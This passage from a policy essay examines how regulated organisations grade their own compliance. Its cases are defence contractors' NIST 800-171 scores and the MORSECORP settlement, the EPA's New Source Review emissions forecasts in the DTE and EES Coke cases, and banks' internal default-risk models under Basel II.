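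The agenda also moved the rule to its list of "long-term actions". LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, notes that this list is for rules an agency does not expect to act on in the next 12 months, and that its dates are typically aspirational. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still expected HHS to finish some of the rule, but probably only the less controversial parts. Those may not include ending the addressable category. Organisations continue under the existing rule until HHS acts, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out, so the clinic with the laptops can still decide for itself which addressable safeguards are reasonable.

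### A score from 110 down to minus 203

Defence contractors do not have this choice. A company that handles sensitive but unclassified military information, such as technical drawings, has to protect it under NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Pentagon's contracts oblige the company to meet all 110 of the standard's requirements, but the company judges for itself whether it has met them.

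A defence contractor reports its self-assessment as a score, starting with 110 points and losing five, three or one for each requirement it has not met. A requirement is worth five points if failing to meet it could let an attacker take over the network or steal large amounts of data. The one-point requirements matter least. A contractor that has met none of the requirements scores minus 203.

Because of the weighting, a company can meet most of the requirements and still score badly. If it meets 100 but misses ten of the five-point ones, it scores 60 despite meeting 91% of the list. The weighting is sensible because an attacker needs only one serious weakness, but it also makes the score sensitive to a few generous judgements. A company that marks four half-finished five-point items as met gains 20 points.

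The contract requires all 110 items, so a company that honestly reports a score of 20 is telling its customer in writing that it is in breach. It could avoid that admission by falsely reporting 110, which would cause a problem only if somebody checked.

### What an outsider found at MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and the Air Force, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. The company admitted these facts in its settlement with the government, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

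A score of 104 leaves room for at most six missing requirements. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, the consultant found that the company had failed to implement 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of the 110. Reasonable disagreement about whether a half-finished control should pass does not explain a gap of 246 points.

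MORSECORP left the old score in the Pentagon's database for another eleven months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It also admitted that until January 2021, the month it reported its score of 104, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. It had been using an outside email host without making sure the host met the Pentagon's security standards.

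The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and the whistleblower in this case received $851,000. A reward of that size raises the chance of detection $p$ without the Pentagon hiring more inspectors. An employee who knows the true score can also spot a false one far more easily than an inspector can.

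The Act is a limited general check on self-scoring, though. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP as only the ninth settlement under a cyber-fraud initiative the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third to focus on this standard. The amounts also would not ruin a large company. The biggest settlements were for about $11 million, including one with the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net, which denied the allegations, as Alston & Bird reports.

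Liability also depends on what the company knew. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first such settlement to rest on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment came out lower. The consultant's report made the case much easier to prove. Other contractors might respond by correcting their scores promptly, or by not hiring a consultant. To discourage the second response, the Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, but both are harder to prove than actual knowledge of a score that a consultant reported in writing.

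A whistleblower case cannot show how common inflated scores are. This one is not evidence of erosion either, because MORSECORP had fallen short of the full list since at least January 2018, three years before it reported the score.

### Outside assessors, and their suspension

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it set up in 2019 and made final in 2024. It left the 110 requirements as they were and changed who would judge compliance. Companies handling only basic contract information would go on certifying themselves, against 15 simple controls. Companies with more sensitive information would need a third-party assessor to check all 110 items. The programme was to arrive in phases:

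| Phase | Planned start | What it brings in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment, against 15 controls at Level 1 and 110 at Level 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Third-party assessment for Level 2 contracts with sensitive information | Suspended |
| Later phases | From November 2027 | Government assessment for the most sensitive work, then full roll-out | Paused |

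The contractor would have hired its own assessor, and experiments with auditors suggest that this arrangement can make findings more lenient. Even so, an assessor with even modest professional standards would have struggled to report a score of minus 142 as 104.

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to begin. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, but for now the Pentagon will rely on their self-assessments and selected assessments by government staff.

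The costs are real, but there are two kinds. Suppose two contractors have both reported a score of 110. One reported truthfully and needs to pay only for the assessor's visit and the paperwork. The other would really score 20, so it must also pay for the security it lacks. This second cost is probably much larger, and the company's existing contracts already required that security. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses to "achieve compliance", which seems to include both costs. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* also suggests that the halt was partly due to companies' difficulties in meeting the standards that already applied. If so, part of the case against checking the scores depends on many of them being wrong.

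The Pentagon also had better reasons. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* that it was short of assessors. A company that met every requirement might therefore have lost a contract because nobody was free to inspect it. Contractors also complained that the Pentagon marked sensitive information inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A small supplier could face the full 110 requirements because an official had labelled a document carelessly. Fixing the labels might save such companies more than relaxing the checks would.

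Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also objected that certification puts too much weight on a company's security at a single moment. This is fair, since a company can pass in March and have weaker defences by June. But a self-assessment has the same flaw, and the one from MORSECORP stayed on file for more than two years.

The suspension has critics. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington, one of Davies's predecessors, argued against loosening the standard (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, which has a stake in the outcome because it accredits the assessors, defended the programme but offered to support cuts in duplicated paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. More than half of those who answered the Pentagon's request for comments backed the pause, as one would expect given that many of them would have had to pay for the assessments.

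Two industry surveys published in August 2026 give some idea of how self-assessment works when contractors don't expect an outside check. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that contractors were growing more confident in their compliance while their ability to prove it fell behind. Both surveys came from companies that sell compliance services to contractors and gain from alarming them, so the result should be treated with some caution. It is still what we would expect to see if self-assessment were starting to erode.

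A task force had 60 days to recommend changes. It asked industry about several ways to simplify compliance, including self-attestation, according to MeriTalk, so the arrangement that CMMC was meant to replace may become part of the reform. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October. But 10 November passed without the outside assessments, and contractors were still grading themselves.

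### Choosing the safeguard and judging the result

HIPAA let organisations decide which safeguards were reasonable, whereas the Pentagon set the safeguards and let contractors judge only whether they had met them. The consultant at MORSECORP could therefore produce a score for the government to compare with the company's own. An investigator who finds unencrypted laptops in a clinic can only argue about what was reasonable there, and the clinic may win that argument, sometimes rightly.

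If HHS finalised its proposal as written, hospitals would be in roughly the same position as defence contractors are now. They would have a more definite list of safeguards and be the first to judge whether they had complied with it. Many might still fall short. In the audits of 2016 and 2017, only about one organisation in seven was doing risk analysis adequately, although it had been compulsory for more than a decade.

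Outside assessors could find such gaps quickly, but only where the rule is specific enough to check against. Under the present HHS rule, assessors would have to decide what was reasonable at each hospital, and two of them could easily disagree about the same one. HHS would therefore do better to decide which safeguards it requires before paying anyone to check for them. The Pentagon has had a list of required safeguards for years. It could start by assessing the contractors that report the highest scores on the most sensitive work, which would take far fewer assessors than it planned to use.

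## Forecasting one's own pollution: permits for changes to US industrial plants

Before altering an old plant, the owner of an American factory or power station forecasts how much pollution the plant will emit afterwards, whereas hospitals and defence contractors judge safeguards they already have. The owner's forecast determines whether the plant needs a permit and modern pollution controls. Since 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its position three times on whether to question these forecasts.

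### Old plants and new controls

Congress created the New Source Review programme in 1977. New plants needed a permit from the start, but existing ones needed one only if their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions. The main expense is the pollution controls that the permit requires. These must be the best available, or even stricter where the air already fails federal standards, and on an old plant they can cut emissions far below their level before the change. An owner who stays outside the programme can save tens of millions of dollars.

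The EPA exempts routine maintenance from the permit requirement, along with changes that raise emissions by less than a "significant" amount, which for sulphur dioxide is 40 tons a year. Until 2002, most industries had to estimate an altered plant's emissions as if it would run at full capacity all year, though a company could avoid the permit by accepting a binding limit on its emissions. Power companies had been able to use their own forecasts since 1992, and EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2002) extended this to other industries to give them more flexibility to respond to changing markets.

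The old test was rather crude because it counted a plant's unused capacity as new pollution. Few plants run at full capacity, so one that emitted 10,000 tons a year and could emit 12,000 would appear to add 2,000 tons even if its operation was not going to change. In 1998 the EPA suggested a compromise in which a company could use its own forecast if it accepted that figure as a permit limit. States objected to the work of writing and enforcing these limits, according to EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Nonattainment New Source Review*. The 2002 rule let companies use their forecasts without accepting them as limits.

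### Forty tons out of ten thousand

Take a smelter whose owner wants to replace some worn-out equipment. The test has four steps:

1. **Baseline.** The owner picks any 24 consecutive months from the past ten years and works out the average annual emissions. (Power companies can go back only five years.) The smelter's baseline is 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide.
2. **Projection.** The owner forecasts emissions in the highest of the next five years, or ten if the project adds capacity in a way that could matter. The forecast is 10,600 tons.
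3. **Deduction.** The owner subtracts any emissions that the plant could have produced during the baseline period *and* that are unrelated to the project. Growth in demand is the usual reason. The owner attributes 590 tons to it, leaving 10,010.
4. **Comparison.** The remaining increase is 10 tons. That is less than 40, so the smelter needs no permit.

Without the deduction, the increase would be 600 tons, 15 times the significant level. To avoid the permit, the owner has to attribute more than 560 tons to demand, so if the estimate of 590 tons is about 5% too high, the project needs a permit.

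The 40-ton threshold is also only 0.4% of what the smelter emits in a year, and nobody can forecast metal prices and breakdowns well enough to predict emissions that accurately. The smelter emits about 27 tons a day, so a repair that keeps it running for two extra days a year would put it over the threshold.

The owner can also make any later increase look smaller by choosing the dirtiest two years in ten as the baseline. In *New York v. EPA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air rules, upheld both the ten-year window and the deduction for demand.

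### Who has to keep records

The same court objected, however, to the 2002 rule's record-keeping clause. An owner who forecast no significant increase had to keep records only if there was a "reasonable possibility" that the forecast would prove wrong. The EPA had not explained how it would catch a bad forecast if the company that made it had also decided that it didn't need to keep records. The court told the agency to justify the clause or replace it.

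EPA (2007) responded by defining "reasonable possibility" numerically. One now exists if the forecast increase is at least half the significant level (for sulphur dioxide, half is 20 tons). One also exists if the increase reaches that threshold only when the deducted emissions are added back, but then the duties are lighter. New Jersey challenged this definition in court and lost in 2021.

The smelter falls into the lighter category because its forecast increase is 10 tons with the deduction and 600 without it. Its owner must write down the calculation and the reason for the deduction before starting work. But the federal rule does not require the owner to send that record to anyone, track emissions afterwards, or report any increase. By claiming a larger deduction, an owner can therefore reduce its later duties as well as avoid the permit.

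Large power stations are easier to check, because other federal rules already require them to measure their sulphur dioxide continuously. At other plants, the EPA may never see the forecast. It cannot count how many owners forecast 35 tons, so there is no good way to tell whether forecasts have become more generous over time.

### The lawsuits of 1999

The first major dispute was over what counted as "routine" maintenance. In November 1999 the government sued seven electricity companies, alleging that they had rebuilt old coal plants piece by piece without permits. The companies said the work was routine maintenance, which the rules had always exempted.

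Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2009), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, studied how power companies reacted to the threat of these suits. They estimated each plant's chance of being a target from its past emissions and investments. Just before the lawsuits, plants whose estimated chance was one standard deviation higher cut their emissions by about 10%. This suggests that companies respond to the chance of detection ($p$ in the penalty account) even before they are sued. It does not show that their earlier judgements were dishonest, since a company that believed its repairs were routine might also have tried to make a suit less likely.

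Under President George W. Bush, the EPA tried to settle the argument in the companies' favour. A 2003 rule exempted the replacement of equipment with equivalent parts if the work cost no more than 20% of what it would cost to replace the whole unit. This bright-line test was very generous. A $65 million overhaul could have qualified if replacing the whole unit would cost at least $325 million. The D.C. Circuit struck down the exemption in 2006 because the Clean Air Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.

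### 7,797 minus 7,797

Four years later, DTE Energy spent $65 million overhauling one of the units at its coal plant in Monroe, Michigan. The day before work began, it sent the state a forecast that annual emissions would rise by 3,701 tons for sulphur dioxide and 4,096 tons for nitrogen oxides. The threshold for a significant increase was 40 tons for each. DTE attributed the entire rise in both pollutants to demand, so by its calculation the project caused no increase and needed no permit.

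The EPA sued, pointing out that breakdowns had kept the unit offline almost 20% of the time and that DTE expected the overhaul to add at least 12 days of operation a year. The agency's expert reran DTE's computer model with and without the overhaul, and found that with it the unit would generate more because it would break down less. DTE had also told another state regulator that demand across its system would fall. DTE replied that this unit would have to make up for a neighbouring one that would be closed for maintenance in 2013. That may well explain part of the increase, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

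The main question in the case was whether the EPA could challenge the company's emissions forecast. In 2013, in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, a divided Sixth Circuit held that the agency could do so without waiting for emissions to rise, but could not turn the system into one of prior approval. The decision left unclear how closely the agency could examine a forecast. When the case returned to the court, the same three judges each wrote an opinion in *United States v. DTE Energy* (Daughtrey, Batchelder and Rogers, 2017).

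Judge Daughtrey thought that DTE had given the EPA nothing to evaluate, and that a company can build without waiting for approval but does so at its own risk. Judge Rogers, dissenting, thought that DTE had followed the rules, which list the information a company must consider but don't specify how to interpret it or which model runs to do. The EPA had admitted in 1998 that there was no specific test for separating demand growth from the effects of a project. Rogers argued that if the agency could go to court over every disagreement, companies would in practice need its permission to build. Judge Batchelder sympathised with this argument but considered the 2013 ruling binding, so the EPA won by two votes to one.

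Rogers was right about the cost of delay, and right that the rules are vague about method. But if a court checks only that a company made a forecast and gave some explanation, a deduction of 7,797 tons would survive review as easily as one of 70. The EPA could reduce the problem by specifying the comparison its expert made. Companies would still make the comparison themselves, but they would have a definite method to follow.

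DTE's emissions did not rise after the overhaul, and a lower court judge was "bewildered" that the government kept suing. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence for DTE's forecast than it seems, because demand fell and, soon after the suit began, the court ordered DTE not to run the unit more than it had before. The company settled in 2020, with a fine that E&E News' *Coal plant deal undermines long-standing EPA-enviro alliance* put at $1.8 million. It also agreed to install controls or switch to natural gas at four other power stations, according to the EPA.

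### Three memos and no new rule

After winning the case, the EPA soon decided not to bring another like it. On 7 December 2017, President Trump's first EPA administrator set out the new policy in a memo, *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (Pruitt, 2017). A company that followed the calculation steps and kept the required records would have met its duties before construction, unless it made a clear error such as using the wrong threshold. The agency would not engage in "second guessing" and would not sue unless actual emissions rose significantly. Days later the Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's appeal (Earthjustice, *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review of DTE Energy Air Pollution Case*), so the EPA kept the legal power to bring such cases, although it had just promised not to use it.

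There is a decent argument for this policy. The 2002 rule was supposed to avoid advance review, and measured emissions are better evidence than two rival forecasts. It also seems odd to litigate for seven years over an emissions increase that never happened.

But the permit is meant to get controls installed before the pollution starts. Measured emissions also don't show what caused an increase. If the smelter's emissions rise by 600 tons, the owner can still attribute 590 of them to demand.

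Pruitt also let companies include in their forecasts an intention to hold emissions down. Unlike a permit limit, this intention is not binding. If the EPA tracks a project for five years, it presumes that any later increase is unrelated to the project, so an owner could keep production low for five years and raise it in the sixth. That would be expensive, and probably makes sense only for an owner who expects a few slow years anyway.

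*Attention NSR Geeks*, from the law firm Stoel Rives, described the result as more "self-governance" for companies. A commentator on JD Supra complained that the EPA was changing the rules through guidance while pretending otherwise, to avoid judicial review.

President Biden's administrator withdrew the memo in December 2022 in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (Regan, 2022). The withdrawal was two paragraphs long and gave no reasons, which made it easy to reverse. Trump's new administrator reversed it on 15 September 2025. Zeldin (2025) noted in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* that the withdrawal had identified no flaw in the old policy and offered no replacement. He announced the change at a White House meeting with industry groups, according to Inside EPA's *Zeldin Revives Trump NSR Policy Aimed At Barring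 EPA ‘Second Guessing’* (2025).

The three memos left the text of the regulation unchanged, but each changed $p$, here the chance that a company is penalized for a bad forecast. But the memos do not bind the courts, or the states and environmental groups that can bring their own suits under the Clean Air Act. Industrial equipment also lasts much longer than a presidency, so a company would be unwise to make a forecast that only the current administration would accept.

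### When emissions did rise

DTE was soon in court again over a different plant, where its subsidiary EES Coke bakes coal into fuel for steelmaking on Zug Island, near Detroit. In 2014 EES Coke asked Michigan to remove a limit on burning one of its waste gases in the ovens. The company concluded from its own analysis that the change was not a major modification, and the state approved it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026).

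In 2016 a neighbouring steel plant began taking less of the gas, so EES Coke had more to burn. By 2018 it was emitting over 3,200 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, up from a baseline of under 2,100. It did not report the increase. The company later attributed the increase to demand. jmaiden (2025), in *Court Adheres to Broad Meaning of “Operator” in NSR Enforcement*, explains that the court rejected this because the ovens could not have burned the extra gas under the old limit. EES Coke also argued that it would otherwise have flared the gas. jmaiden thought this deserved more attention when the court set the penalty, which seems fair, since flaring also releases sulphur dioxide.

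In February 2026 the court imposed a penalty of $100 million for the missing permit. The total penalty was $100,000,001, which leaves one dollar for the failure to report. The court found that the defendants had saved about $70 million by not complying, according to the Justice Department's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. On those figures alone, a company that put its chance of being caught below 70% would have expected to gain by breaking the rule.

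The case is consistent with the 2017 policy because emissions actually rose. The Trump administration's lawyers were still defending the penalty on appeal in August 2026 (Law360, *Feds Urge 6th Circ. To Affirm $100M DTE Clean Air Act Penalty*). The case also shows how slow enforcement can be when the agency waits for measured emissions. Michigan was still reviewing the company's application for the missing permit in November 2026, eight years after the increase and twelve after the forecast (Tavares, 2026, *State reviews Zug Island coke plant's air quality permit application*). The court found that emissions from the plant had caused asthma attacks, heart attacks and early deaths.

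### Startups, shutdowns and malfunctions

Courts gave the agency less discretion over a different exemption. The EPA used to suspend its limits on toxic air pollutants while a plant was starting up, shutting down or malfunctioning. Operators wanted this partly for a practical reason, which was that some controls work badly until they are hot. But the operator was usually the first to decide that a malfunction had occurred, and the limit stopped applying just when emissions could be highest.

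In 2008 the D.C. Circuit struck down the exemption because the Act requires these limits to apply continuously, so a new administrator could not restore it by memo. State air plans contained similar exemptions, and in 2015 the EPA told 36 states to remove or correct them. Some of those state exemptions survived because the same court threw out much of the order in 2024, holding that the agency had not made the findings the Act required to reject automatic exemptions.

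### Does strict review keep old plants dirty?

Industry's best argument is that New Source Review discourages desirable upgrades. Suppose new parts let a plant emit 3% less sulphur dioxide per unit of output. The parts also make the plant cheaper to run, so it produces 5% more, and its emissions rise from 10,000 tons to 10,185. The owner needs a permit and may have to buy expensive pollution controls, so it may keep the old parts. If the extra output would have replaced production at a dirtier plant, the upgrade would have reduced total pollution.

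There is some evidence for the objection that the programme discourages upgrades. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, found that it reduced modifications at existing plants in New York State without doing much to speed up the closure of dirty ones. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found signs that stricter enforcement reduced investment at vulnerable coal plants, but no clear effect on those plants' fuel efficiency or emissions. If the lost projects had been mainly efficiency upgrades, the harm should have appeared there. The objection is also partly to the lenient treatment of old plants. If they had to meet modern standards regardless of any changes, upgrading would not trigger the cost of meeting them.

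The *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, a bill in the House of Representatives, would instead count a change as increasing emissions only if it raised the plant's maximum *hourly* rate. Duke Energy argued for an hourly test under the existing rules and lost in the Supreme Court in 2007. The bill would also exempt projects focused on reliability, efficiency and safety, according to Mondaq. It reached the House calendar in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us.

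The smelter shows how much depends on the test. Assume that it could emit 12,000 tons a year at full capacity, and that the new equipment lets it run for longer without raising its hourly rate:

| Test | Increase counted | Permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity all year, as before 2002 | 2,000 tons a year | Yes |
| Owner's forecast, no deduction for demand | 600 tons a year | Yes |
| Owner's forecast with the deduction | 10 tons a year | No |
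| Maximum hourly rate, as in the House bill | None | No |

The bill would take much of the judgement away from the owner, because an outsider can check an hourly rate far more easily than a five-year forecast. But it would do this by ignoring extra hours of operation, which were the whole dispute at Monroe.

The EPA has been loosening other parts of the programme. In July 2025 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have made companies keep more records and stick to the emission cuts they subtract in their calculations. Environmental groups challenged the withdrawal, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Termination of Emissions Accounting Plan Challenged in Court* (2025). EPA (2026) also proposes letting companies do some construction before they receive a permit, which may make it harder for a regulator to insist on a different design.

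## Measuring one's own risk: bank capital models

A large bank estimates the chance of default for every company it lends to, and in many countries those estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold. The owner of an old coal plant, by contrast, makes one forecast per project, and the regulator may never read it. Bank supervisors have kept more control than the EPA, since they approve a bank's models before the bank can rely on them. They also collect data on what each bank predicted and which borrowers later defaulted, so researchers can check banks' judgement far more thoroughly than that of hospitals or power companies.

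### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds most of its loans with borrowed money, mainly deposits. The rest comes from its shareholders and is called capital. If a bank has lent €100 million, using €92 million from depositors and €8 million from shareholders, it can lose up to €8 million and still repay its depositors in full. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, because the same profit then gives them a higher return and because governments tend to step in when a bank fails. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

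The international minimum comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators whose members agree to write its standards into national law. Its first accord, in 1988, set the minimum at 8% of *risk-weighted* assets. Each asset counted at a fixed percentage of its value, from 0% for the safest assets to 100% for company loans. A €10 million company loan therefore needed €800,000 of capital, whether the borrower was a thriving manufacturer or a restaurant chain close to bankruptcy. The restaurant chain would pay more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to lend to it.

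The second accord, Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, tried to fix this by letting banks replace the fixed weight with one calculated from their own estimates. Banks know their borrowers much better than a regulator does, and a bank with safe loans would no longer need as much capital as one with bad loans.

Getting a model approved was demanding. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), a German bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, then check it annually and adjust it if defaults didn't match its estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the paper's data applied. The rules made capital requirements slightly lower on average under the models to compensate those banks for the expense, so regulators intended some of the reduction.

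### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula. (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based".) For a loan to a company, the capital requirement is

$$K = \left[ LGD \cdot N\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\; G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \cdot LGD \right] \cdot \frac{1 + (M - 2.5)\,b}{1 - 1.5\,b}$$

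where:

- $K$ is the capital required, as a share of the loan.
- $PD$ is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year. The bank always estimates this.
- $LGD$, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. The bank estimates it under the advanced version of the approach, and the regulator supplies it under the simpler "foundation" version.
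- $M$ is the maturity of the loan in years.
- $N$ is the standard normal distribution function and $G$ is its inverse.
- $R$ measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. It is very nearly $0.12 + 0.12\,e^{-50 \cdot PD}$, with a reduction for smaller firms.
- $b = (0.11852 - 0.05478 \ln PD)^2$ adjusts for maturity, because long loans have more time to go bad.

The risk weight is $K$ multiplied by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%. The loan's risk-weighted assets are the risk weight multiplied by the exposure at default, which is the amount the borrower would owe at the time of default.

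For loans with an $LGD$ of 45%, a maturity of 2.5 years and a $PD$ of 1%, the $N$ term gives a default rate of 14% in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. At 45% lost per default, the bank would lose 6.3% of its lending. The formula subtracts the 0.45% that the bank expects to lose in an ordinary year, which its provisions and income should cover. The maturity adjustment multiplies the remaining 5.9% by 1.26, so $K$ is 7.4% and the risk weight is 92%.

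| Bank's estimate of $PD$ | Default rate in the bad year | Capital, as a share of the loan | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 70% |
| 0.25% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 49% |

If the bank halves its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, it needs about a quarter less capital, although the loan itself hasn't changed.

A supervisor may need years to find out that the bank's 0.5% estimate was wrong. If the bank has 100 such borrowers, the true annual default rate is 1%, and defaults are independent, there is still a 37% chance that none defaults in a given year. The Committee knew that estimates would be unreliable, and chose the once-in-a-thousand-years standard partly to leave a margin for errors. But that margin is the same for every bank, so a bank whose estimates are consistently too low can use it up.

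### One company, two sets of rules

German supervisors could not examine every model at once, so for several years each of the 45 banks had some loans under its own approved models and others still under the fixed weights. Each bank reported default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected its required capital. A company that borrowed from two of these banks might have one loan in each group. Both banks would then estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one could reduce its required capital by estimating low.

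Behn and colleagues used this overlap to test the models. For the same company in the same year, estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For the median company, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The gap alone does not show which bank was wrong, but the defaults do:

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Under banks' own models | Still under fixed weights |
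|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower estimated risk defaulted more often. Errors were proportionally largest in the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, where understating risk reduces required capital the most. Banks had put the chance of default for these loans at 0.06% on average, but 0.53% of them defaulted. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their lending, an increase of 76%. The lowest quarter accounts for €24.4 billion of that additional capital.

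The interest rates suggest that the banks' lending staff had a better idea of the risk than the reports to supervisors implied. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. But banks with less capital also reported lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year, which fits a motive to reduce the capital they must hold.

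Banks underestimated risk mostly on new loans. If they had simply lowered their risk estimates for existing loans once a model was approved, supervisors would probably have noticed. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before, and by 2010 the difference was one percentage point. The models rely partly on soft information, such as a view of the company's management, so a loan officer can lower a risk estimate by leaving out an unfavourable impression, without changing the model.

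The clause protected less as banks made new loans under it, which is closer to erosion than anything in the record on grid security or defence contractors. However, the decline does not seem to have continued. The difference in accuracy between the two groups of loans narrowed from 1.6 percentage points in 2008 to 1.0 in 2012.

### Banks that disagreed about the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared reports from 15 banks on nearly 15,000 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

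Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with default estimates about 0.07 points lower. Across a portfolio, the difference in default estimates between a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could be a percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted assets by about a third. The pattern was stronger for private companies, which have less public information available that could contradict a bank's view.

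The study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it cannot show whose were right. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when the older rules determined their capital. But estimates from the banks with less capital were also worse at explaining the interest on the loans they arranged. If these banks were merely more optimistic, that interest should have reflected their optimism too.

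The pattern of underreporting across borrowers is weaker evidence of banks' motives than it looks. Behn and colleagues expected underreporting to be worst for safe borrowers, because a small cut in a low risk estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected it to be worst for risky borrowers, because a bank has to cut a high estimate by more to save the same amount. Both teams found what they expected. The results may be compatible, since the estimate for a risky borrower can be off by more percentage points but by a smaller proportion than the estimate for a safe one. But if the same curve relating estimated risk to required capital can predict either pattern, we can learn little from finding one of them about why banks underreported risk.

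The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 large international banks' risk estimates for the same sets of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For outlying banks, the differences could change a capital ratio of 10% to one as low as 8% or as high as 12%. The Committee also examined risk weights across more than 100 banks and attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real differences in what the banks owned. For its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 banks assessed a hypothetical trading portfolio, and their results also varied widely.

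### Losses on the trading desk

Trading offers a quicker test, because prices change every day. Banks measure trading risk with "value at risk". At the usual 99% level, this is a loss the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 days per quarter. Each day with a bigger loss is called a breach.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average rose from 0.09 per quarter before 2007 to 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. The average for the whole period was 0.54, which looks acceptable but obscures that rise.

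A financial crisis surprises nearly everyone, so the increase alone proves little. The study adjusted for each bank's usual record and for conditions common to all banks in a given quarter. After a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, the bank had an average of 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Taking more risk doesn't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should exceed that figure no more often than before.

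A bank in trouble might also just have bad models. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a penalty threshold. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank already past that threshold has less to lose from another breach. Banks just past it had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Some of that difference may have arisen because whatever caused the first five breaches was still happening. Sizova, using a larger sample, also found that banks underreported trading risk.

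The penalty was weak. A bank's capital charge was three times its reported value at risk if it had four breaches or fewer in a year, and the multiplier rose with further breaches, reaching its maximum of four at ten. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million over the period that the rules use. If the bank reports this accurately, its charge is $300 million. If it reports $70 million instead, it will have about 13 breaches a year (assuming normally distributed returns), so the maximum multiplier applies and its charge is $280 million, which is $20 million less than if it had told the truth. A supervisor could also order the bank to repair the model or stop using it. But under the formula alone, a bank that was going to understate its risk would reduce its charge most by understating it a lot.

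### Could the estimates have been honest?

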